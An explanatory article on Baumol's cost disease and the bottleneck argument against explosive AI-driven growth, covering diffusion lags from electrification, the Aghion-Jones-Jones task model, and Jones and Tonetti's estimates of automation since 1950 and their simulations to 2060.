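# Baumol's cost disease and the bottleneck argument against explosive growth from AI

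## Why might very capable AI fail to make economic growth explode?

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of activities that improve slowly to take a growing share of spending, which pulls down overall growth. The American economist William Baumol described it in the 1960s, using examples such as teaching, live music and city government. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (working paper 2017, book chapter 2019), builds this idea into a model of AI and suggests that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". According to this bottleneck argument, AI could become extremely good at most work and still leave growth at an ordinary pace, because the remaining work would limit total output.

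Explosive growth means growth of world output at about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. An economy growing that fast doubles in size every two years and eight months and is almost fourteen times as large after a decade. US income per person, by contrast, has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, the record from which Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts. At 2% a doubling takes 35 years, and the whole century and a half brought a rise of roughly twentyfold. Growth of 30% would cover the same ground in a little over eleven years. (World output also rises with population, so the two rates measure slightly different things, but the gap between them is far too wide for that to matter.)

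The steady 2% growth is itself puzzling, because the period included electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. In a passage quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones observes that none of these seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. The blog's author, who edits the journal that published Jones's article, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

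Those who expect AI to break the pattern point out that an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. At present extra machines bring diminishing returns because somebody has to operate them, so a farmer who is already driving one tractor has little use for a second. Machines that could do everything a worker does would remove that limit. Output could be used to build more machines, which would produce more output without waiting for more people, and some of them could do the research that improves the next generation. Jones, one of the three economists behind the AI model, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects bottlenecks to slow the acceleration.

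### Baumol's two sectors

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divided the economy into activities where output per hour of work rises year after year and activities where it rises only occasionally. Baumol thought the difference lay mostly in the role of labour. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can cut them. In teaching or live performance, the labour is what the customer pays for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half person-hours to perform, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that. Baumol granted that the distinction was a matter of degree, since jet travel had raised the productivity of visiting lecturers and recordings were a close substitute for concerts.

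Workers can move between the two sectors, so in the long run a school has to match the pay rises that factories offer, even though its teachers teach no faster than before. Rising productivity offsets the higher wages in factories but not in schools, so the cost of a lesson rises without limit relative to the cost of factory goods.

The effect on growth depends on whether people keep buying the lessons. Suppose they do, and always want one unit of factory goods with one unit of teaching. Call the pair a basket. The economy has 100 workers, half in factories and half in schools, and at the start each produces one unit. Factory productivity then doubles every decade, while school productivity never changes.

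| Year | Output per factory worker | Factory workers | Teachers | Baskets | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 10 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 30 | 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |
| 40 | 16 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 6% |

Each doubling of factory productivity frees workers, who move into teaching because extra factory goods are worthless in this economy without extra lessons to match. As the factory workforce shrinks, each doubling frees fewer workers than the one before. After forty years the factories are sixteen times as productive as they were and employ 6% of the workforce instead of 50%. Total output has not quite doubled, and it can never more than double, since 100 workers can teach at most 100 lessons. Labour is the only cost in this economy, so the cost disease appears as a rise in teaching's share of spending from half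 to 94%.

Baumol's own algebra covers the general case. If productivity in the improving sector grows at a rate *r*, and the economy keeps the outputs of the two sectors in a fixed ratio, then total output grows at

*r* / (1 + *K*e^(*rt*)),

where *t* is time and *K* is the number of workers in the stagnant sector for each worker in the improving one at the start. The table is the case *K* = 1. The fraction 1 / (1 + *K*e^(*rt*)) happens to be the improving sector's share of the workforce, so the formula has a simple reading: overall growth equals the improving sector's growth multiplied by its share of workers. Progress in the factories never slows down. It just applies to less and less of the economy, and growth tends to zero.

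This example is most relevant to AI if factory productivity becomes infinite overnight instead of rising over forty years. All 100 workers then move into teaching, and output doubles. After that, further improvements in the factories add nothing to output.

The ceiling comes from the fixed proportions, and Baumol did not think they held everywhere. He expected services that customers can do without to shrink as their prices rose, and gave hand-made pottery and the staffing of stately homes as examples. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. With fixed proportions it is zero. If it were exactly one, people would keep dividing their spending equally between goods and lessons whatever the prices, half the workers would stay in the factories, and output would rise by 41% every decade for ever. If it were above one, people would spend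 a growing share of their money on the cheap factory goods, and growth would speed up. If it were below one, they would spend a growing share on the expensive lessons, and output would have a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. With an elasticity of one half, it would be four times the same economy's starting output.

Economists who study AI apply this reasoning to tasks rather than whole sectors. Tasks are the steps needed to produce output, done either by people or by machines. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, every task is essential, and a task that stays slow becomes a weak link, or bottleneck, whose low output holds down total output however plentiful the others are. A well-known version of this idea is Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A weak link can be a cheap, unglamorous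 part of the process. Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Software accounts for about 2% of US spending, and Conversable Economist notes that if all of it became free and unlimited tomorrow, output would rise, but the increase would be far from unlimited.

### Factories, computers and the diffusion lag

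A new technology may also do little for growth because firms take a long time to learn how to use it. The diffusion lag is the delay between a technology's arrival and its full effect on output, while firms adopt it and reorganise around it. The economic historian Paul David made the classic case for it in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, using the electrification of American factories as evidence.

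Edison opened the first central generating stations in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors still supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in US manufacturing at the end of that decade. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives a share of just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Electric motors therefore took almost forty years from the opening of the first stations to supply half of manufacturing's mechanical power.

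Slow adoption caused only part of the delay, because for a long time the factories that did buy motors gained little from them. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Early adopters of electric motors kept the building, the layout and the belts, and used the motors to turn sections of the old shafting, each of which drove a group of machines. Engineers called this arrangement group drive.

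The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Walls no longer had to support shafts and belts, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. A change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judged that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from each unit of labour and capital.

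*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reproduces a passage from David's 1990 article on why manufacturers took so long to electrify. David's main explanation was that their steam-age factories still worked, so scrapping them was not profitable. Architects and engineers also had to work out new designs for each industry and site, and power from the utilities was expensive until its real price fell sharply in the years after 1914.

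Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth not explained by growth in the amounts of labour and capital. In US manufacturing, TFP had grown by less than 1% a year for some three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute only part of this to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. The episode is good evidence that redesign can take decades, but weaker evidence of how much electricity alone raised productivity.

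David wrote about electrification with computers in mind. In July 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow had written in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that it was too early to look. He estimated that computerisation of the US economy in the late 1980s had got about as far as electrification of its factories had at the start of the century, at least twenty years before the surge in productivity.

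The same reply applies to the early figures for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on aggregate productivity small so far, and attributed most of the recent rise in US productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, with most of the transition yet to come.

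Other Federal Reserve research is consistent with this. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. This doesn't show that AI is further along than electricity was in the factories of 1904, because David's percentages measure how much of the work electricity did, whereas a firm can count as an adopter of AI while using it for very little. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a survey of executives, describes adoption as widespread but shallow and finds that measured productivity gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that firms, rather than the technology, set the pace of adoption (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026).

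### How a lag differs from a bottleneck

Bottlenecks limit the size of a gain, while lags affect only when it arrives. If output doubles, the ceiling in the two-sector example, over ten years, that adds about 7.2 percentage points to annual growth. Over thirty years, it adds about 2.3. Growth then returns to its previous rate. Economists call this one-time rise in output a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which raises the growth rate lastingly. A doubling could produce growth of 30% a year only if firms realised all of it in under three years, and growth would then slow again.

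The same arithmetic for larger gains shows how much depends on the ceiling.

| Eventual gain in output | Added growth per year if it takes 10 years | Added growth per year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Tenfold | 26% | 8% |
| Thousandfold | 100% | 26% |

Slow adoption alone is therefore a weak argument against explosive growth. If AI could eventually multiply output a thousandfold, even a transition as slow as electrification would bring growth close to the explosive range. A low limit on how much AI can raise output is a much stronger objection, because it allows at most a few years of very fast growth, however quickly AI is adopted.

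Bottlenecks and lags overlap in practice. Weak links delay the gains from automation as well as limiting them. In Jones's account, growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which takes time. A bottleneck that firms can remove by reorganising is in effect a lag. An old factory full of shafts and belts was a weak link of this kind, because the electric motor could do little until the owner replaced the building. Baumol was concerned with bottlenecks that remain however firms reorganise. The 1920s show traces of both kinds. Once manufacturers had rebuilt their plants, their TFP rose by 76% in a decade, but TFP in the private economy as a whole rose by only 22%, because farming and much else improved far more slowly.

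Early in a technology's life, the data can hardly distinguish a long lag from a low ceiling on its effect. Suppose that five years after an invention, output is 2% higher than it would otherwise have been. Firms may have made one fiftieth of the changes that will eventually double output, or they may have made all the changes they ever will, with the technology confined to a small corner of the economy. In both cases the technology is improving fast, more people are using it, and its effect on total output is barely visible. The Federal Reserve figures for AI are ambiguous in the same way. With use so shallow, a long lag would also produce a small effect on productivity, so finding one is almost no evidence of how high the ceiling is.

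Firms and industries that have adopted a technology most fully are more informative than the average. David and Wright found that in the 1920s, the industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, and that this link strengthened over the decade. A similar pattern among heavy users of AI would suggest a temporary lag. If firms that had reorganized around AI still gained little, a bottleneck would be the better explanation.

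Economists have cited computers in support of both arguments, and the record partly supports each. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) lists as its first possible explanation that computers were not "everywhere", since they made up a small share of output and of the capital stock. The economist Daniel Sichel had estimated that between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and that of software by about 15%, but the two generated income equal to only 0.9% and 0.7% of GDP. Multiplying growth by share, as in Baumol's formula, gives a contribution of about 0.26 percentage points a year. David accepted this calculation but found it unsatisfying, because a small share explains why computers added little but not why TFP growth in the rest of the economy had collapsed since the 1960s.

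Growth in output per hour then recovered, from only 0.8% a year between 1988 and 1996 to near 2% by the end of the 1990s. Pethokoukis thinks this vindicated David, although David reported at the time that most academic economists thought it too early to attribute the recovery to a structural cause. Jones explains the same decades by weak links. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, and US growth is still about 2% a year. A lag can explain the timing of the recovery, but not why such a large improvement in computing left the long-run growth rate where it had been since the 1870s.

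## How do Aghion, Jones and Jones show that unautomated tasks can cap growth?

A model that treats AI as more automation has to fit the long record of steady US growth, and the simplest model of automation doesn't. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but need more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. Aghion and colleagues start from a stripped-down version of his model. One worker produces one unit of a task. Once somebody has automated the task, one unit of capital can produce it instead. Total output is then

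*Y* = *A* *K*^α *L*^(1 − α),

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is the general level of technology and α is the weight of the automated tasks in the economy. If *A* grows at a rate *g*, output per worker ends up growing at *g*/(1 − α). Suppose *g* is 1% a year. Growth is then 1.5% if α is a third, 2% if it is a half and 10% if it is nine tenths. Better technology raises output, the economy invests part of the extra output in machines, and the machines raise output again. The more tasks machines can do, the less the fixed number of workers weakens this loop.

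More automation therefore always means faster growth. It also means a larger share of income for the owners of capital, because that share equals α. But for most of the twentieth century, both US growth and capital's share of income were fairly stable. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had suggested one explanation, that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead kept the set of tasks fixed and lowered the elasticity of substitution, σ, below one. In the formula above it is exactly one, so a plentiful supply of some tasks can always make up for a scarcity of others.

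### A ceiling for every automated share

Machines now do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest. Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets *K*/β, and each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − β) of labour. Output is

*Y* = *A* [β^(1/σ) *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − β)^(1/σ) *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The formula is much easier to read when σ is one half. With *A* and *L* both set to 1, it becomes

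1/*Y* = β²/*K* + (1 − β)².

More capital shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. If machines do half the tasks, output is 2 with one unit of capital and 3.96 with a hundred, and no amount of capital can push it past 4. People working without machines would produce 1.

| Automated share (β) | Output with *K* = 100 | *K* = 1,000 | *K* = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
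| 0.5 | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 93 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | none |

For any σ below one, the output ceiling with unlimited capital is *AL*(1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)). This formula assumes that workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. With nine tenths of tasks automated and σ at one half, output could rise at most tenfold if the displaced workers did nothing, but a hundredfold if they moved, because each remaining task would then have ten times as many workers.

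A hundredfold ceiling still leaves room for a lot of growth. An economy growing at 30% a year would take about seventeen and a half years to multiply its output by a hundred. The ceiling also depends heavily on σ. With the same nine tenths of tasks automated, it is tenfold if tasks combine in fixed proportions, a hundredfold if σ is 0.5 and 100,000-fold if σ is 0.8.

Baumol's cost disease shows up in how income is divided. In the example with half the tasks automated, when capital rises from 1 to 100, its share of income falls from 50% to 1% because the automated tasks become so cheap, while total wages nearly quadruple.

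### Steady growth while the last tasks disappear

The ceiling holds for a given share of automated tasks, so growth can continue if that share keeps rising. When σ is below one, automation acts like an improvement in workers combined with a dilution of capital. This surprised Aghion and colleagues, because automation gives machines more to do and so might be expected to act like an improvement in machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that each time the unautomated share of tasks halves, the labour on each remaining task doubles, while capital has to spread over more tasks. Spreading capital is worthwhile as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour.

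If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do each year, growth settles at θ/(1 − σ). With σ at one half, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2%. At that rate, the automated share rises from zero to 63% after a century, 90% after 230 years and 99% after 460. Growth is no faster at 99% than at 90%, because machines still take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

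In their simulation, growth settles at 2% a year as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about a third, so labour keeps about two thirds even when people do almost none of the tasks. Automation raises capital's share by giving capital more tasks, but capital accumulation offsets this by making those tasks cheaper. For example, suppose σ is one half, the economy invests 21% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and growth is 2%. The capital stock then settles at three years' output, and capital's share of income at one third.

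This result holds only if θ is modest. In the same economy, with *A* equal to 1, growth of 30% a year would require people to lose about 15% of their remaining tasks every year. Investment could not supply machines that fast, so machines would become the scarce input. Workers would go back to some tasks that machines could in principle do, and growth would be about 16%, the rate at which the economy could build machines. Trammell and Korinek describe this regime, in which capital and labour become interchangeable at the margin although some tasks still need people. Growth can therefore become very fast before automation is complete, but only while automation outpaces investment. If automation stopped at any share below 100%, the ceiling for that share would bind again.

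The speed of automation is an assumption in all these cases. Aghion and colleagues say they have no strong basis for choosing one path over another, and the choice affects growth. The steady path above also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. In a second simulation, general technology improves by 2% a year, and automation follows a path that keeps capital's share of income constant for 150 years. Growth then accelerates, because each improvement in technology feeds through a larger automated sector. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes a route to steady growth that depends on less special conditions, which Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu found in 2024. In their model, machines also get better at the tasks they already do. That lowers capital's share while automation raises it, and the two effects can balance long before most tasks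 are automated.

In a review of Aghion and colleagues, Philip Trammell praised the first simulation as a strong argument that AI will bring "more of the same". He thought the model was arguably the most reasonable account of past automation, and in it, nearly all work can be automated without any change in growth. Seth Benzell, the other reviewer, objected to the model's assumption that the economy always invests a fixed share of its output. In some of his own models, automation moves income from young people, who save, to old people, who spend, and the fall in investment can leave later generations poorer.

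### Automating research

So far *A* has grown at a given rate or not at all. Aghion and colleagues next have the economy produce new ideas through a set of research tasks, which are also weak links for one another. The number of new ideas each year is *A*^φ multiplied by research effort. Earlier ideas make new ones easier to find if φ is positive and harder to find if it is negative.

If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, the number of human researchers eventually limits the output of ideas, however much computing power the laboratories buy. As long as φ is below one, this automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

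If machines keep taking over a fraction θ of the remaining research tasks, ideas grow in the long run at

(θ/(1 − σ) + *n*) / (1 − φ),

where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. In the older theory, by Charles Jones, the first term is missing, so growth in ideas depends on a growing population of researchers. Automation can replace population growth by concentrating the same researchers on fewer tasks. With σ at one half, θ at 1%, a constant number of researchers and φ at zero, ideas grow at 2% a year. If φ is −2, they grow at only 0.67%. In either case growth is steady. Trammell found this part incomplete, since automating research is presumably itself a product of research, and the model takes its pace as given.

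### Two kinds of explosion

Full automation removes this limit, because no human task remains to hold back the others. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Trammell thinks the objection that infinite output is physically impossible misses the point, because growth of 2% a year for ever is impossible too. The types describe how growth behaves until something outside the model stops it.

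Full automation of goods production leads to Type I. Output is simply *A* times *K*, and it grows at

*g* + *sA* − δ,

where *s* is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. As technology improves, each machine produces more, so the economy can build new machines faster. The growth rate itself then keeps rising.

Full automation removes the ceiling on growth, but the resulting Type I explosion can start slowly if machines produce little when they work alone. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year in the economy that invests 21% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. If a unit of capital working without people produces one unit of output a year, growth starts at 18% and passes 30% after about 23 years. If it produces only a third of a unit, growth starts at 4% and takes about 78 years to reach 30%.

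Full automation of research can produce a Type II explosion even if people still make all the goods, because *A* multiplies the output of every worker. Better ideas therefore speed up even the tasks that only people do. The extra output funds more research machines, which produce more ideas. If φ is positive, each round is faster than the last. In a simplified version of the equations, technology grows at a rate proportional to *A*^φ. With φ equal to one and initial growth of 2%, *A* doubles in 25 years, doubles again in the next twelve and a half and again in a little over six, and becomes infinite in year 50.

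The condition on φ is hard to meet. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that correspond to a φ of about −2. At that value, automating research alone would not sustain exponential growth with a constant population, let alone an explosion. If goods production is automated too, this problem goes away, because output can then grow by adding machines even when new ideas are scarce. Trammell points out in his review that fully automating both goods and research in this model always produces a Type II explosion, however hard ideas become to find. He thought this could have been the headline result, and complained that Aghion, Jones and Jones do not quite state it in the chapter.

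### Why an elasticity of one is different

In these examples, an explosion requires machines to do every task in goods production or in research if σ is below one, but only a large enough share of them if σ equals one. In the earlier example with half the tasks automated, raising capital from 1 to 100 when σ is one lifts output from 2 to 20 instead of 3.96, and every further hundredfold rise in capital lifts it another tenfold. Labour still slows growth but never caps output, so a strong enough feedback between capital and ideas can overcome labour's drag.

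The test is whether the feedback strengthens as it goes round. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, calls the relevant number the loop gain. Write β_G for the automated share of goods tasks and β_R for the automated share of research tasks. If output is proportional to *A*, the loop gain is

[1/(1 − β_G)] × [β_R/(1 − φ)].

The first factor measures how strongly better ideas increase capital, and the second measures how strongly more capital increases ideas. Output becomes infinite in finite time if their product is above one. If φ is one half and half the tasks in each sector are automated, the product is two, so automating half is enough. Even if φ is −2, automating slightly more than three quarters of the tasks in each sector is enough.

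The condition for an explosion is correct, but the proof printed in 2019 contained a mistake. Charles Jones has annotated his copy of the chapter to say that the last step is wrong, and that Trammell pointed out the error and supplied a correct proof. In December 2025 Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found a shorter proof that he called elegant.

### The authors' own limits on explosions

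Aghion and colleagues list several reasons why these explosions might not happen. Some essential tasks may resist automation, which would again cap growth. Ideas may also get harder to find, even for machines. Researchers have to learn more before they reach the frontier of knowledge, though an AI that can absorb far more than a person may escape that problem. People also find the easiest ideas first, and a better researcher, they write, "would not change what is in the pond". In their model, running out of easy ideas can stop an explosion that comes from research alone, but not one in which machines also make all the goods.

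Physical laws can hold growth back even after full automation. The model's single technology term *A* improves every task at once, which is an optimistic assumption. Computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, whereas power plants have become only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem limits how much of the heat in a power plant can become useful work, and greater intelligence cannot change that limit. Aghion and colleagues therefore give each task its own productivity and suppose that a superintelligence raises it without limit in some tasks but not in others. With σ below one, the tasks with limited productivity determine output. Output is limited in much the same way if an AI improves itself explosively at cognitive work while physical work remains essential and improves slowly.

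This rules out infinite output in finite time, but it limits growth less than a task that needs people would. A country that cannot make its power plants more efficient can still build more of them. If machines can cheaply do all the tasks that improve slowly, output can keep growing with the number of machines, and growth can accelerate if those tasks improve even a little.

The last limit concerns incentives. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues suppose that each innovation has two steps, and that machines can do the first but only people can do the second. A firm that pays for the human step earns profits until the next innovation replaces its product. As AI makes the first step almost instantaneous, the replacement comes sooner, profits shrink, and firms stop paying for human research. Growth then falls towards zero. Aghion and colleagues add two qualifications that weaken the argument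 considerably. If AI can also do the second step, growth can explode. And if speeding up the first step costs money, firms will stop paying for that too once profits disappear, so AI would never get fast enough to halt growth.

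## How strong is the brake, judged by past automation?

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the strength of the brake depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks and the speed at which machines take over tasks, and they had to assume values for both. Jones and Tonetti look for evidence on both in US data since 1950, then simulate growth under AI. Their paper is a draft, and its figures have changed between versions. Those below come from version 0.4 (March 2026) unless another date is given.

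### Measuring automation since 1950

In their model, productivity grows because machines get better at the tasks they do, because people get better at theirs, or for other reasons, such as better products. Automation adds nothing at the moment it happens. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves no money at first. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people and the task now improves at their pace. This gives a simple equation:

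TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

The baseline is people's own improvement plus growth from other sources. Official statistics include TFP growth and capital's share but not the baseline, so Jones and Tonetti calculate it by subtracting the part due to automation from the growth in labour's productivity. As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, that part is *x*/(1 − σ) a year, where *x* is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year.

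In US private business between 1950 and 2023, labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year and *x* averaged 1.7%. With σ at 0.3, automation explains about 2.4 percentage points of growth, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share of income averaged 35%. The unrounded figures imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

This estimate of the gap is a minimum only if machines tend to take over tasks that use more labour than average. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms mostly automated tasks that used little labour, the true gap could be smaller.

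Estimates of σ come from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A 2022 meta-analysis estimates an average elasticity of 0.3, and some newer estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ because the estimates include the effect of handing whole tasks to machines. They also point to computers, whose share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power has soared. If σ is below one, the share should fall in this way, but the fall doesn't show how far below one σ is.

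The automation rate is the least certain input. Nobody had recorded which tasks American firms automated in which decade, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry that people could in principle do, and to estimate how much of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, the automated share in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Every task counts equally, which Jones and Tonetti say their model requires, but this makes the result depend on how the list divides up the work. If the list split assembly into ten tasks but left management as one, assembly would count ten times as much as management in the automated share.

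### How much growth automation explains

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950 in private business and agriculture, or after 1987 in the other industries.

| Sector | People's tasks automated each year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Actual TFP growth | Share of TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
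| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 8.5 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 | 1.8% | 50% |

If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of 42%, and further improvements in those tasks would have added little to growth. The calculation assumes that inventors would not have redirected their efforts towards the remaining tasks.

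The loss for private business is 1.0 percentage point of growth a year, about half of the long-run growth in US income per person. That fits the "around half" given in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. The result supports the bottleneck argument, since better machines alone would have achieved little. But it also means the economy has kept growing by removing bottlenecks, so the past record doesn't rule out faster growth if AI removes them faster.

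These findings depend on σ. With σ at 0.1, machines' lead in private business falls to 2.2 points and the loss to 57% of TFP growth. With σ at 0.5, the lead is 6.2 points and the loss is 134%, so TFP would have fallen. Another reason to doubt the second case is that it requires a baseline of −0.9% a year or worse, which would cut productivity roughly in half over 73 years. So either σ is lower than 0.5, or ChatGPT's automation rate is too high.

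Halving the automation rate weakens the results far more. The baseline could then be as high as 1.1% a year, which is nearly all of TFP growth. The minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. Machines may still have improved much faster than people, but we could no longer infer that from the data. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results.

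### Making some tasks infinitely productive

The same model gives a quick estimate of what AI could add by becoming perfect at part of the economy's work. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share *s* of GDP and becomes infinitely productive, while the output of every other task stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ is one half, 1/*Y* is again a sum with one term for each group of tasks, and each group's share of GDP equals its term's share of the sum. If a group's output becomes infinite, its term falls to zero. If that term was a third of the sum, 1/*Y* falls by a third and *Y* rises by half.

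Software accounts for 2% of US GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and by 0.9% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by 19% if σ is 0.3 (they give 18%).

These gains are small partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. It assumes that workers who lose cognitive jobs produce nothing elsewhere and that nobody builds more machines for the remaining tasks. The gain is much larger if the workers move to other tasks, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. The table assumes that cognitive workers are half the workforce and are as productive in their new jobs as the people already there.

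| After cognitive work becomes infinitely productive | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of all other tasks stays fixed | 19% | 50% |
| Displaced workers move to other tasks | 48% | 100% |
| Workers move, and capital grows in step with output | 169% | 300% |

The 18% figure is therefore a better estimate of the immediate effect than of the eventual one. All six numbers are still level effects, and even the largest, a fourfold rise in output, equals only about five years of growth at 30% a year.

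### Simulating growth to 2060 and beyond

In their simulations, Jones and Tonetti let automation depend on research. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They also assume that ideas become harder to find as they accumulate (φ = −2).

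If machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth, which amounts to about 0.3 extra points of growth a year. Some of this extra growth is unrelated to AI, because the historical estimates imply that other sources have been reducing growth by 0.6% a year, and the simulation lets this drag fade to zero.

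In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so growth must pass 30% sometime between 2040 and 2060. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, a rate the US economy has not sustained since then, so its dates are more useful as years from the start. Growth takes about twenty years to reach 10%, and income takes about forty to become infinite.

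Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases, and the last few tasks determine how each one ends. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the third, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. They chose that rate by introspection, guided by the low baseline in their historical estimates. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

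The three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years if machines improve at their historical pace, but separate before 2060 if machines improve at the computer industry's pace. All three fit the record up to 2023, so we can't tell from historical data which is right. A permanent need for people in a few tasks could therefore prevent an eventual explosion while barely changing growth figures before the explosion would have happened.

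The results have changed with each version, as the January and March drafts and Jones's slides from May 2026 show.

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in every sector, points a year | at least 5 | at least 3 | |
| Share of private-business TFP growth lost without new automation | nearly all | 87% | |
| Income in 2060 relative to trend, if past patterns continue | +19% | +13% | +15% |
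| Growth in 2040 at the computer industry's pace | | nearly 10% | 13% |

A later version seems to use a lower elasticity. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post, describes a version with σ at 0.2, in which machines take over about 2% of people's remaining tasks each year and growth in 2040 is the same 13%. None of the versions reaches explosive growth by 2040.

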